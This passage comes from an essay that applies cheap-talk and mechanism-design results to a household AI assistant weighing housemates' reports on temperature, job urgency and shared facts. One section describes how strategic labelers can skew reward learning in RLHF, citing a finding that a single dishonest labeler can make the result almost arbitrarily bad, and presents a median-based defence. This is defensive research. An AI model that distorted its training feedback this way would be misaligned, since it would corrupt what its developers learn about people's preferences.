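The table gives the captured gain for strangers who know only the distribution of tastes, and the typical distance from the best compromise in a five-person household (own arithmetic). An assistant that asks nobody captures none of the gain and is typically 1.03 °C from the best compromise.

| Rule | 2 people | 3 people | 5 people | 21 people | Typical miss, 5 people |
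|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal average | 75% | 56% | 36% | 9% | 0.83 °C |
| Bayesian, two buttons | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.52 °C |
| Bayesian, best equilibrium | 86% | 82% | 79% | 76% | 0.47 °C |
| Plain median | – | 60% | 43% | 13% | 0.78 °C |
| Median with fixed reports | 75% | 78% | 76% | 75% | 0.50 °C |
| Average with a capped dial | 89% | 84% | 80% | 76% | 0.46 °C |

Four of the six rules end up within a few points of each other in any house of five or more. They differ mainly in how badly they fail when an assumption is wrong.

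If the assistant doesn't know how tastes are spread, the median with fixed reports is the safest of these. People stay honest even if the fixed reports are in the wrong places, and the loss is modest. In a house of three where every taste lies close to 20 °C, fixed reports at 18.7 and 21.3 °C are never the median, so the rule does as well as the plain median, at 60%. The two-button assistant with the same mistaken belief about the spread of tastes would do much worse than one that never asked.

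The median with fixed reports is also the easiest to defend to the people it affects. The assistant can publish the whole rule in two lines, anyone can check the setting against the reports, and the assistant can truthfully say "you can't do better than telling the truth", which it couldn't say of a corrected average. This seems a good enough reason to make the median the default in a house of three to ten people who know each other, as in most shared houses. The few extra points from the capped average are worth it only for two or three people who don't know each other's tastes, such as strangers sharing an office for a day.

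In a hall of hundreds, knowing the spread of tastes matters more than which rule the assistant uses, because the average taste hardly varies when tastes are independent. Both simple rules stay biased however many people take part. In the warm-leaning group, strategic averaging tends to 20.9 °C and the plain median to 21.7 °C, while the true average is 21.3 °C (own arithmetic). Renault and Trannoy's bounds favour averaging in a polarized group. If 51% of residents want 24 °C and 49% want 16 °C, the median is 24 °C and averaging gives about 20 °C. But they also construct a case where the median does better. If 60% of people are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and the rest are at exactly 0.4, the average taste is 0.28, the median is 0.33, and strategic averaging gives 0.4.

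Choosing between the average and the median is partly a choice of values. The average doesn't move if two people change their minds by the same amount in opposite directions. If two newcomers arrive, one wanting 16 °C and the other 24 °C, a median between those temperatures doesn't move. Both properties seem fair, but no rule that gives a unanimous group what it wants can have both.

### People who label training data

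A shared assistant can also learn preferences during training, before anyone uses it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labelers compare pairs of a model's outputs. A training procedure infers what they value from their choices, and the model learns to produce more of it. Labelers may disagree about how the model should behave, and each can then distort their answers, much as Ann did when she typed 0.7.

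*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with k labelers, who each compare n pairs of outputs. Every labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an output, and the aim is to maximise the average reward across labelers. A strategic labeler answers all the comparisons as someone with different weights would. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can do better this way than by answering honestly, whatever the others do.

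Two recent methods for labelers who disagree fail this test. One maximizes total reward, and the other protects the worst-off labeler. For the first, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one strategic labeler among k can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one labeler disagrees strongly with all the others. She overstates her preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about, and this gives her great influence over the features that do matter. This can't happen with a thermostat, because there is only one thing to report on and a report can't go beyond the ends of the scale.

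Making honesty every labeler's best strategy can also lower the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, any method with this property, called strategyproofness, can end up with at most 1/k of the best achievable average reward. With five labelers, that is 20%, and more data doesn't raise the limit. Their proof turns the training problem into a vote and applies Gibbard's theorem on voting, which leaves only two kinds of strategyproof method. Either one fixed labeler always gets their favourite, or the method only ever chooses between two fixed options. Other labelers may hate the favourite, and everybody may find the two options worthless.

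These are worst cases over every possible set of preferences, so the 20% isn't comparable with the 76% that the median with fixed reports captures on average in a house of five. The theorem doesn't apply to the thermostat because temperatures, unlike a model's possible behaviours, lie on a line, and each person likes them less the further they are from one favourite.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a remedy, the pessimistic median, that restores some of that structure. They assume that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The method first estimates each labeler's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature separately and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable values within the margins.

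Honesty is then only approximately best. With d features, the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), times a factor that is larger when the labeler's comparisons cover some possible behaviours poorly. A labeler might gain by steering the model towards any possible behaviour, so the comparisons have to cover all of them well, whereas ordinary guarantees in this field only require good coverage of the best one.

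With k labelers who each make n comparisons, the loss in average reward has two parts. The first comes from using medians instead of averages and shrinks like √(d/k) as labelers are added. The second comes from estimation error and grows like k√(d/n), so keeping it constant when the number of labelers doubles requires four times as many comparisons from each (own arithmetic). This second part has the factor k even if all the labelers want the same thing.

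The first part shrinks only if labelers' weights are spread evenly around their average. Suppose 60% of labelers mildly like a feature, with a weight of 0.1, and 40% strongly dislike it, with a weight of −1. The median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34, so the method turns the feature up when it should turn it down, however many labelers it has (own arithmetic). A developer who adopts the method to protect against manipulation would override a minority with strong preferences, and that minority would have no way to tell the developer.

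## Asking for rankings when everyone wants more of the assistant

Ann and Bob also give the assistant jobs, such as finding a plumber or chasing a refund, and it has limited time each day. Each job has an urgency from 0 to 1 that only its sender knows. All values are equally likely, and the urgencies of different jobs are independent. The assistant gives each job a priority equal to its best estimate of the urgency. Ann wants top priority for her job even if it could wait a month.

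### Why every job ends up urgent

With the heating, a person whose taste was 0.5 had no reason to lie, and believable messages could cluster around that point. A queue has no such point, because Ann prefers a higher priority however urgent her request is. If one label got her a higher priority than another, she would never use the lower one. All the labels she uses must therefore lead to the same priority and the same estimate of urgency. That estimate must be 0.5, the average before she said anything. Babbling is the only equilibrium, and the surviving share is zero.

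Adding more priority labels doesn't help the assistant tell which jobs are more urgent. Suppose the queue offers "low", "normal" and "urgent", and everyone is honest in the first week. Bob sees his "normal" job wait three days behind Ann's "urgent" one, so he marks his next job urgent. Soon every job is marked urgent, and the assistant takes them in order of arrival. If the designer adds "critical", every job will be marked critical. Asking people to type an explanation doesn't help either, unless the assistant can check it.

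The argument assumes that Ann doesn't care how long Bob waits. Suppose instead that she counts a delay to his job half as much as a delay to hers, and the assistant can do only one of the two jobs today. She expects his urgency to be 0.5, so she wants to go first only if hers is above 0.25, and otherwise she honestly says "not urgent". The assistant then gets 75% of the benefit of knowing her urgency exactly (own arithmetic), so plain labels may work tolerably well in a queue shared by friends.

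The argument also assumes that the assistant is never indifferent between two responses. Arieli and colleagues give an example in which an indifferent listener picks at random, with probabilities that make the sender indifferent too, and the messages then carry some information. But they prove that such outcomes are generally inefficient when the sender's goal doesn't depend on the truth.

### Ranking your own jobs

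A person with two or more tasks for the assistant can believably say which matters more. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) explains why, using examples such as a professor who recommends students to an employer. The employer has no reason to believe her if she calls all of them excellent, but he can believe her when she says which of two is better, because she can't rank one higher without ranking the other lower.

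Suppose Ann has two jobs, and the assistant asks only which is more urgent. The more urgent of two such jobs has an average urgency of 2/3 and the other 1/3, so the assistant gives the job she names a priority of 2/3 and the other 1/3. Say her benefit from a job is its urgency times its priority. If the urgencies are 0.9 and 0.2, the true ranking gives her 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.67, and the false one gives her 0.43 (own arithmetic).

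She can't gain by ranking a less urgent job above a more urgent one, as long as a higher priority is worth at least as much for the more urgent job as for the less urgent one. Any false ranking of a longer list contains two neighbouring jobs in the wrong order. Correcting such a pair never hurts her, and repeating this leads to the true ranking, so no false ranking is better for her than the true one. Chakraborty and Harbaugh assume only this condition, a similar one for the listener, and jobs that look alike before she speaks. Their result holds however much she would like to exaggerate.

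Grouping also works, as long as the assistant fixes the size of each group beforehand. Ann would answer honestly if asked to "name the two most urgent of your five", but she would mark all five if asked to "mark the urgent ones".

Ann may still prefer to give less detail than the assistant wants. Suppose she has three jobs, and the assistant starts a job today only if its expected urgency is above 0.6. If she ranks all three, their expected urgencies are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so the assistant starts only one. If she names her top two without ordering them, each has an expected urgency of 5/8, so it starts both. Chakraborty and Harbaugh use these numbers for a professor with three students, and suggest that such gains may explain why some elite schools inflate grades or hide them from employers. The assistant, rather than Ann, should therefore choose the form of the question.

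To find how much a ranking conveys, take k jobs. The job in position j from the bottom has an expected urgency of j/(k + 1). These k evenly spaced estimates have a variance of (k − 1)/(12(k + 1)), compared with 1/12 for urgency itself, so the surviving share is

(k − 1)/(k + 1).

That is 33% for two jobs, 67% for five and 82% for ten (own arithmetic). Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that a full ranking approaches full information as the list grows, if each job's urgency is drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. Coarser questions keep much less: with ten jobs, sorting them into a top five and a bottom five keeps 62%, and naming only the most urgent one keeps 22% (own arithmetic).

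### Whose jobs are more urgent

Suppose Ann's two jobs have urgencies of 0.9 and 0.8, and Bob's have 0.2 and 0.1. Each sends a ranking of their two jobs, and the assistant estimates urgencies of 2/3 and 1/3 for each person. It does Bob's first job before Ann's second, although hers is four times as urgent.

The estimates from a ranking of k jobs always add up to k/2, so the assistant can't learn from it whether the whole list is more urgent than usual. That accounts for most of the missing information, about 75% of it with two jobs and 55% with ten (own arithmetic). The average urgency of ten independent jobs doesn't vary much, so the assistant loses little by not knowing it.

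The loss is much larger if Ann's jobs tend to be urgent at the same time, for example when she is about to move abroad. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe an analyst ranking stocks whose values all depend partly on the direction of the market. A long enough ranking reveals everything about each stock except that common factor. If half the variance in urgency comes from the kind of week Ann is having, her ranking can't convey more than half of the information, however many jobs she lists (own arithmetic).

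### When Ann's aim has nothing to do with urgency

So far, Ann has gained more from a high priority on an urgent job than on one that could wait. She may instead want as much of the assistant's effort as possible, whatever the urgency, and value that effort four times as much for her concert tickets as for the boiler. She would then always rank the tickets first.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, proved that for any preferences of this kind, the assistant can still find a question that Ann has no reason to answer falsely, provided that it knows her preferences and she has information on at least two matters. The two urgencies can be drawn as a point in a square, with a line through the middle of the square. Ann says which side of the line the point is on. If she prefers one answer, the assistant can rotate the line. After half a turn the two answers have changed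 places, so she prefers the other one, and at some angle in between she must be indifferent. The assistant uses the line at that angle.

For the tickets and the boiler, the dividing line is where the boiler's urgency equals 0.32 plus 0.36 times that of the tickets. The assistant can ask which is more urgent and use this line to interpret the answer. If Ann says "the boiler", it estimates an urgency of 0.74 for the boiler and 0.44 for the tickets. If she says "the tickets", it estimates 0.26 and 0.56. Saying "the tickets" instead of "the boiler" raises the tickets' priority by 0.12, which she counts four times, and lowers the boiler's by 0.48, so both answers benefit her equally. The assistant learns 69% of what there is to know about the boiler and 4% about the tickets (own arithmetic, from a formula in the 2007 paper).

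This honesty is fragile because Ann tells the truth only when she gains nothing by lying. If she wants the tickets five times as much and the assistant assumes four times, she always says "the tickets". Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that, under mild conditions, communication is still possible when there is a small chance of such a mistake. The assistant still learns from Ann if she is the type it expects, while the unexpected type always gives the same answer.

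When the sender's payoff is a weighted sum of the priorities, she can in principle reveal nearly everything except along one dimension. If Ann wants two jobs equally, she could state exactly how far apart their urgencies are. This keeps 50% of the information, compared with 33% for a ranking (own arithmetic). But if she cares even slightly more about whichever job is more urgent, she will overstate the gap. A ranking becomes more reliable, because she has a reason to get the order right. For a real household, the plain ranking seems the better choice.

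### Rationing the word "urgent"

Ann can rank jobs only if she sends several at once. If she sends them one at a time, the assistant can instead limit how often she says "urgent". *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein 2005, published in 2007) analyzes a strict form of this limit. Each person labels many similar decisions and must use each label exactly as often as it is expected to be true. The assistant treats the labels as true and applies a rule chosen in advance. If one job in five is really urgent, Ann has to mark exactly 20 of every 100 jobs as urgent.

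Rankings help even in a small case. In the extended version of their paper, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) consider two people and two yes-or-no decisions, about which each person cares either mildly or strongly. With a single decision, everybody claims to care strongly, and a coin flip settles any disagreement. With two decisions, each person must say "strongly" about exactly one. When the two people disagree and one cares more, the person who cares less now wins a quarter of the time instead of half. The same numbers apply if Ann and Bob both want the assistant on Monday evening and again on Tuesday evening (own arithmetic).

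Honesty within the quota is best because Jackson and Sonnenschein require the rule to be efficient on average, before anyone knows how urgent their jobs will be. Suppose Ann could gain by systematically shuffling her labels among her jobs. Bob would be unaffected, because her labels would come up as often as before and would still be unrelated to his. A rule with that shuffling built in would then be better for her and no worse for him, so the original rule would not have been efficient.

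A quota still forces some false labels, because the number of truly urgent jobs seldom matches it exactly. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced false labels shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions. If one job in five is urgent, the share is about 10% for 10 jobs, 3% for 100 and 1% for 1,000 (own arithmetic). Without a quota, everyone marks every job urgent, so 80% of the labels are false.

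Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, found that the original theorem was slightly too strong, because with three or more labels people may lie more often than the quota forces them to. Suppose Ann must use "today", "this week" and "whenever" once each, and has two jobs for today and one for this week. She could tell only one lie by calling one of today's jobs "whenever". But she may prefer to tell two, calling that job "this week" and the job for this week "whenever". The share of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows, and the original theorem holds when there are only two labels.

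Every equilibrium of the scheme approaches the intended result, so there is no babbling equilibrium. An honest person comes close to the intended benefit whatever the others do. With three or more people, the rule also needs a check for groups who coordinate their labels. The assistant must commit to enforcing the quota and acting on the labels within it, whereas it can interpret a ranking however it thinks best.

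Lotteries can reveal some of how much people care about their choices in a single day. Suppose the assistant has two slots, morning and evening, and both Ann and Bob prefer the morning. Arieli and colleagues describe a rule that gives each a 50% chance of the morning and then auctions the evening. The winner gives up some of their chance of the morning in exchange, so the bids reveal who cares less about the difference between the slots. Another economist had shown that, under certain conditions, this is the best rule available without payments. Arieli and colleagues prove that the result is still less efficient than what a planner who knew everyone's preferences could achieve.

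### How rankings and quotas fail

People can raise a job's score by adding filler below it when the assistant scores a ranking by position. If Ann sends one real job, the assistant estimates its urgency at 0.5. If she adds nine jobs she doesn't care about and ranks them below it, the estimate rises to 10/11, or 0.91 (own arithmetic). A proportional quota has the same weakness, since every five trivial jobs let her mark another job urgent. Signs of padding include lists that keep getting longer, cancelled jobs, and results that people never open. The assistant can remove the incentive by giving everyone the same number of ranked places, or the same number of urgent labels a month, however many jobs they send.

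Jobs that plainly differ in importance cause a subtler problem. If the sink is leaking and Ann knows the assistant has a sensor under it, she may rank her holiday photos first and the leak second, expecting the assistant to deal with the leak anyway. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a professor who promotes a weak student because the strong one will do well at interview. When people do this, one kind of job will always be at the top in the logs, or jobs with obvious deadlines will be oddly low.

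A ranking can stay believable when a person cares slightly more about one job than another. In one of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's models, Ann wants every job's priority set half the scale's length higher than the assistant does. Her comparison of two jobs stays believable if she cares less than three times as much about one as about the other. If the gap between her and the assistant is the full length of the scale, the limit falls to 5/3. With six jobs whose importance to her varies by no more than a factor of ten, at least two must be within that lower limit of each other (own arithmetic). The simplest remedy for larger differences is to have people rank similar jobs together, such as repairs against repairs and errands against errands.

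A quota also assumes that the assistant knows how often each person's jobs are urgent. If Bob is caring for a sick parent and two in five of his jobs are urgent, a quota of one in five forces him to mislabel at least 20% of his jobs, however long the scheme runs (own arithmetic). The assistant can't find out by asking him, because everyone would claim a high number. It also can't tell from his behavior, because he and a housemate who exaggerates would both use up their quotas every month and complain.

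A quota that covers a short period works worst when urgent jobs arrive together. Suppose that in one week out of five all ten of Ann's jobs are urgent, and in the other weeks none are. A weekly quota of two urgent labels makes 32% of her labels false, and more jobs per week don't lower that share. If the quota covers a whole year, the share falls to about 4% (own arithmetic). A sign of this problem is that Ann labels two jobs urgent every week, while the missed deadlines are concentrated in a few weeks.

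A longer period is harder to manage because Ann has to save labels for later. Jackson and Sonnenschein's result for decisions spread over time holds only if people are patient enough. An impatient person will use up the year's labels early. Someone who keeps having bad weeks may want to leave the scheme, which Jackson and Sonnenschein allow only if she leaves entirely. If she could withdraw from single decisions, she could label her jobs falsely and then back out wherever the result didn't suit her.

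## Checking one person's report against another's

Rankings and quotas limit what a person can claim, but they don't show whether any particular claim is true. The assistant can sometimes find that out from another person. Suppose Bob now works from home too, so he knows as well as Ann how cold the house gets during the day, while the other housemates are out. Let s be the best setting for the whole house that day. Ann and Bob both know s, but the assistant doesn't.

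### Two witnesses to one fact

Ann and Bob both want the house 0.1 (0.8 °C) cooler than s, because the housemates who are out feel the cold more. If Ann alone knew s, she could credibly send only two different messages. But Bob knows s too, so the assistant can ask them both privately and act on the warmer report. Suppose s is 0.6 and Bob says so. If Ann says 0.5, the setting stays at 0.6. If she says 0.7, it rises to 0.7, which is further from what she wants. Neither can gain by lying if the other tells the truth, so the assistant learns s exactly. The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that two people who both know a fact can reveal it fully this way if their biases point in the same direction, however large those biases are.

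Ann has only a weak reason to be honest, though, since she does equally well by saying 0.5. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, points out that the two can agree beforehand to distort their reports. If both say 0.5, each gets the 20 °C they want, and neither has a reason to break the agreement. They don't need an agreement if Bob hears Ann before he speaks, because once she says 0.5, he does better by repeating it than by correcting her. Krishna and Morgan proved that no equilibrium reveals everything when Ann and Bob speak in turn.

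Honest mistakes also cause problems. Battaglini supposes that each person has a tiny chance of misjudging the fact. If the reports are 0.5 and 0.6, one person has probably made a mistake, and if either is equally likely to have made it, the assistant's best guess is 0.55. Ann's report counts for half, so when the other person reports 0.6, she can report 0.4 to get the 0.5 she wants (own arithmetic). Battaglini proved that when there is only one thing to report, truthful exact reports are never an equilibrium if such mistakes are possible, whatever the biases.

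Now suppose Bob wants the house 0.1 warmer than s instead. He would want to expose Ann if she understated s, but the assistant can't tell whether Ann is understating or Bob is overstating. If, for example, Ann says 0.4 and Bob says 0.5, one of them is lying. If Bob is right, Ann lied, and she gains from any setting between 0.3 and 0.5. If Ann is right, Bob lied, and he gains from any setting between 0.4 and 0.6. To deter both lies, the assistant has to choose a setting of 0.3 or less, or 0.6 or more.

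Battaglini found that such a setting always exists if the two favourites are no further apart than half the range of possible facts, which here is 4 °C. At that distance, one informed person could only babble. But the assistant hasn't committed to a response in advance, so it would answer reports of 0.4 and 0.5 with 0.3 only if it believed that s was 0.3, which neither person has claimed. Battaglini doesn't consider these equilibria plausible either.

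### Asking each person about the right thing

The assistant also controls a noisy ventilation fan, with speeds from 0 to 1. The best temperature T and the best fan speed F for the house depend on how cold and damp it is, which Ann and Bob both know. Suppose Ann wants the house cooler than T but agrees with the assistant about the fan, while Bob wants the fan slower than F but agrees about the temperature. The assistant can then ask Ann about the fan and Bob about the temperature. Ann's answer affects only the fan, so she has no reason to lie, even if she wants the house much cooler than T.

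Battaglini showed that this works for almost any pair of biases, because the assistant can ask about combinations of the issues. Suppose Ann wants both the temperature and the fan speed 0.1 lower than is best for the house, while Bob wants the temperature 0.2 higher than is best and the fan speed at its best value. The assistant asks Ann for the best temperature, T, and Bob for T + F, where F is the best fan speed. It sets the temperature to Ann's answer and the fan speed to Bob's answer minus Ann's.

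The assistant can ask Ann about the temperature even though she wants it lower, because every 0.1 she takes off the temperature adds 0.1 to the fan speed, and she dislikes the noise as much as the heat. The table shows a day when T is 0.6 and F is 0.3 (own arithmetic).

| Reports | Temperature | Fan speed | Ann's loss | Bob's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Ann says 0.5 instead of 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
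| Bob says 1.0 instead of 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In general, the assistant lets each person move the decision only along a line on which that person and the assistant like the same point best. With squared losses, this line is at right angles to the person's bias. Ann's and Bob's lines cross at a single point unless their biases point in the same or exactly opposite directions. The published version of the paper, Battaglini (2002), stresses that full revelation is possible however large the conflict is.

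If any temperature and any fan speed were possible, no two answers could contradict each other, so the assistant would never have to guess who lied, and rare mistakes would do little harm. Ann and Bob also couldn't sustain a joint lie. Both would gain if the house were 0.02 warmer and the fan 0.06 slower, which requires Ann to say 0.62 and Bob 0.86. But if Bob says 0.86, Ann does better to say 0.58, which leaves Bob worse off than if both had been honest (own arithmetic). Battaglini proved that with squared losses, the honest reports are the only pair that both would stick to.

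The assistant needs to know the direction of each person's bias. If Ann really wants the fan only 0.05 slower, she understates the temperature by 0.025, or 0.2 °C, which hardly matters. Errors matter more when the two biases point in nearly the same direction. If the angle between them is 5 degrees, a small error in what Ann observes can move the decision by about 11 times the size of the error (own arithmetic).

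Battaglini opens with the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Supporters of tighter rules talked almost entirely about health and the environment, and opponents about jobs. The example matches Battaglini's method only loosely, because each lobby argued about the issue it cared about most, while the method would have legislators believe each lobby about the other issue.

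### When the answers point off the scale

The deterrent can weaken when a setting reaches the end of its scale. Suppose it is so damp that F is 1, with T still at 0.6. Ann says 0.5 and Bob truthfully says 1.6, so the fan speed should be 1.1, which is above the maximum of 1. If the assistant runs the fan at full speed, Ann gets the cooler house without the extra noise that was supposed to deter her, and her loss is 0.01 instead of 0.02 (own arithmetic).

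Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, give the example of a policymaker who divides a fixed budget among education, the military and health care. She consults a left-wing analyst who wants more for education and a right-wing one who wants more for the military. If one of them lies, the two reports together may call for more than the whole budget.

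They proved that full revelation is possible exactly when the policymaker can answer every pair of conflicting reports with a decision that neither possible liar would prefer to the honest outcome. She can always do this if the two biases together are no larger than half the greatest distance across the range. Ann's bias has a size of 0.14 and Bob's 0.2, so together they are well under the limit of 0.71 (own arithmetic).

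With larger biases, whether full revelation is possible depends on the directions of the biases. If both people want a cooler house and a slower fan, the assistant can respond to any contradiction between their reports by setting 24 °C and full fan speed, which both hate. This makes full revelation possible for biases of any size. If their biases point in opposite directions on some issue, and one person's bias is more than half the scale on every issue, full revelation is impossible, however small the other's bias is.

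These responses to contradictory reports can be drastic even when the reports differ only slightly. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore ask what is possible if nearly matching reports must lead to nearly the same decision. Full revelation then fails for Ann and Bob, and would fail even if their biases were a hundredth of the size. The assistant can still learn something under fairly mild conditions, as long as the biases aren't exactly opposite.

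*Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) describes a case in which the decision maker responds more reasonably to conflicting reports. Two experts with the same preferences choose to run the same test, so both see the same result. In one example, the decision maker starts out 45% sure of something, and the test moves this to 30% or 60%. If the reports contradict each other, he knows that someone lied but not who. He then settles on 40% and does what is best for him at that belief, which both experts like less than the outcome of honest reports.

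But the experts choose the test that suits them. In the example, they wouldn't honestly report the result of a test that settled the question, because they most dislike what the decision maker does when he is certain. The method also works only if both experts see exactly the same result. In a house, people misread thermometers and forget what time it was, so most contradictions would be honest mistakes. An assistant that punished them would soon lose everybody's cooperation.

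### Three housemates who know each other's tastes

People who have lived together for years may know each other's tastes well. Baliga, Corchon and Sjöström (1997), in *The Theory of Implementation When the Planner Is a Player*, come closest to describing an assistant shared by such a household. In their model, everybody except the planner knows everybody's preferences. They all send cheap-talk messages at the same time, and the planner then does whatever she thinks best. Earlier theory let planners threaten terrible outcomes if the messages didn't match, but Baliga and colleagues rule out any threat that the planner wouldn't want to carry out.

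With three or more people, honesty is always an equilibrium. The assistant asks each person for everyone's taste, and if one person's account differs from the rest, it believes the others. In the example of the three housemates with tastes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the third can claim to want 1, but the other two say 0.9, so the assistant sets the true average, 19.2 °C. When the same three people exaggerated to a literal assistant, they got 18.7 °C. With only two people, the assistant can't tell whose account is false, and Baliga and colleagues assume at least three.

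Two of the three housemates can still collude. If the housemates at 0.1 and 0.2 both falsely report that the third wants 0.3, the assistant sets 0.2, or 17.6 °C. Their losses fall from 0.09 and 0.04 to 0.01 and 0. Neither wants to back out, because the setting would return to 0.4 if either told the truth (own arithmetic). A majority check is therefore weakest in a house that has split into factions.

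Babbling is still an equilibrium, and Baliga and colleagues use a version of Farrell's test for new claims to ask when someone could persuade the planner to abandon it. Suppose the assistant ignores everybody and sets 20 °C, and the housemates know whether the house leans warm, with an average taste of 0.7, or cool, with an average of 0.3. Someone who always wants 0.9 would say "we lean warm" in either case, so the assistant learns nothing from it. Someone who wants 0.7 in the warm house and 0.3 in the cool one would say it only if it were true, so the assistant should believe them.

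A planner who can't commit fails at some goals that a committed planner could reach, because credible objections don't always exist. She also reaches some that a committed planner couldn't, because she can respond to the way people are talking. Baliga and colleagues suggest a middle course in which she commits only to limits on what she may choose. The assistant, for example, might promise never to set the temperature below 17 °C.

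### When each person knows only a piece

Often nobody knows the whole fact. Three housemates may each have an impression of whether the boiler is failing, and one who disagrees with the others may be honest, so the assistant can't treat the disagreement as evidence of a lie.

Feddersen and Gradwohl, in *Decentralized Advice*, describe experts advising a city on whether to build a solar plant. The experts want it built if it is at least 50% likely to be cost-effective, but the city manager wants to be 75% sure. Suppose the plant is equally likely to be cost-effective or not, and each of three experts has a private signal that is right 60% of the time. The plant is 77% likely to be cost-effective if all three signals are good, and 60% likely if two are. So the manager builds only if all three experts say "good".

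An expert's answer therefore matters only when the other two have said "good". In that case he wants the plant built even if his own signal is bad, because the probability is still 60%. So he says "good" whatever his signal is. The other two reason the same way, so the manager learns nothing. The arithmetic here is mine, based on their argument.

Now a second city, whose manager builds if the probability is at least 25%, hears the same three answers. She refuses only if all three say "bad", so an expert's answer changes her decision only when the other two say "bad". Even if his own signal is good, the probability is then only 40%, and he wants to say "bad". The first manager therefore gives him a reason to say "good" after a bad signal, and the second gives him a reason to say "bad" after a good one. But a good signal makes it more likely that the other two are good as well, which is when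 his answer affects the first manager's decision. If a good plant is worth 1 to him and a bad one −1, saying "good" after a good signal gains him 0.152 through the first manager and loses him 0.048 through the second. After a bad signal, saying "bad" gains him 0.152 through the second and loses him 0.048 through the first (own arithmetic), so all three experts now tell the truth.

Feddersen and Gradwohl note that the argument also covers a single listener if the advisers are unsure how cautious she is. Full honesty requires the advisers to answer simultaneously and the listeners to see each answer. Advisers with very good information would rather issue one joint recommendation, so their listeners should insist on seeing the separate answers.

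This problem is worse in large groups. Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, the current version of *Learning from Strategic Sources*, explains why a small chance of disagreement can ruin a consultation. Suppose a new boiler for the student hall may be bad, middling or good. Everybody wants a good one and nobody wants a bad one, but only the manager wants a middling one. Each student privately forms a favourable or unfavourable impression and says yes or no. The manager counts the answers and decides.

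Suppose a student has a 20% chance of forming a favourable impression of a bad boiler, 50% of a middling one and 80% of a good one. A good boiler is worth 1 to a student and t to the manager, and a bad one is a loss of 1 to each of them. If a middling boiler is impossible, Chen's formulas imply that the students in a large hall can tell the manager everything as long as t is below 16. If a middling boiler has any chance, however small, the limit drops to 4. With a t of 10, the manager of a large enough hall would then learn nothing instead of everything (own arithmetic).

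Suppose 1,000 students answer honestly. The manager expects about 200 yeses if the boiler is bad, 500 if it is middling and 800 if it is good. She wants the boiler if it is middling or good, so she buys it if more than about 340 students say yes. A student's answer affects her decision only if the count is right at that line, and then the boiler is almost certainly bad or middling. He wants neither, so he says no whatever his impression. The other students do the same (own arithmetic).

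The limits of 16 and 4 measure how far one answer can shift the odds. Students are willing to say yes only if, at some number of yeses, the manager wants the boiler but would not want it with one fewer. If students answer honestly, replacing one unfavourable impression with a favourable one multiplies the odds of a good boiler against a bad one by 4 × 4 = 16. In a large hall where a middling boiler is possible, students almost always say no, so a "no" gives almost no information about the boiler, and changing one "no" to a "yes" multiplies the odds by only about 4.

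If t is below 4 and a middling boiler is unlikely enough, the manager learns something from the answers. Students with an unfavourable impression always say no, and those with a favourable one occasionally say yes. The expected number of yeses stays below a fixed limit however many students there are, so the manager of a huge hall acts on a handful of yeses. Chen proves that in any such equilibrium the students and the manager agree on the best decision at every possible count. If the count always revealed the boiler's true quality, they would disagree whenever it showed a middling boiler. The manager therefore sometimes buys a bad boiler or rejects a good one, however many students answer. A more detailed questionnaire doesn't help, because students in a large enough group effectively reduce any scale to two answers.

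The theorems don't give the group size at which honest answers collapse, so they are of little use for a house of six. For the hall, they suggest a remedy if the manager can commit to a procedure in advance. She can publish two majority rules, one with a threshold near 340 and one with a higher threshold, and pick between them at random. A student's answer may then also matter at the higher count, where there is a real chance that the boiler is good. Chen shows that the right mixture restores honesty and gives the manager the decision she wants. The second threshold has much the same effect as Feddersen and Gradwohl's second city.

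### Whether there is anything to check against

Before comparing reports, a designer should ask whether anyone else knows the truth about what a person is reporting and would gain by exposing a lie. When Ann and Bob both wanted a cooler house, each knew the truth but had no reason to correct the other. When they wanted opposite things, each had a reason, but the assistant needed a third witness to know whom to believe. No one in the student hall knew enough to contradict anyone else's report.

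Comparing reports can't verify private tastes. If Ann tells a house of strangers that she likes 22 °C, Bob may suspect that she really likes 21 °C and want to prove it, but he knows no more about her taste than the assistant does. Atakan and colleagues note that comparing reports can't detect misleading advice when what one person knows is unrelated to what the other knows.

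## Attaching a cost to reports

A false report can cost Ann something even if nobody else can confirm what she likes. To discourage lying, the cost has to grow with the size of the lie. A flat fee is the same for an honest person and a liar, and it also discourages people from speaking. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, the people who hold the facts bear a cost to report them and typically never reveal everything. The decision maker may do better by barring one side from reporting.

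### How a cost stops the exaggeration

Sally, the job applicant, wanted her employer to overrate her ability by a small amount b. When talk was free, she raised her claim every time he marked it down. Now suppose that claiming m when her ability is t costs her k(m − t)². Say she overstates by v, and the employer expects this and subtracts v. If she claims slightly more, his estimate moves towards the one she wants, and she gains at a rate of 2b. The lie also becomes more expensive, at a rate of 2kv. The two balance at

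v = b/k.

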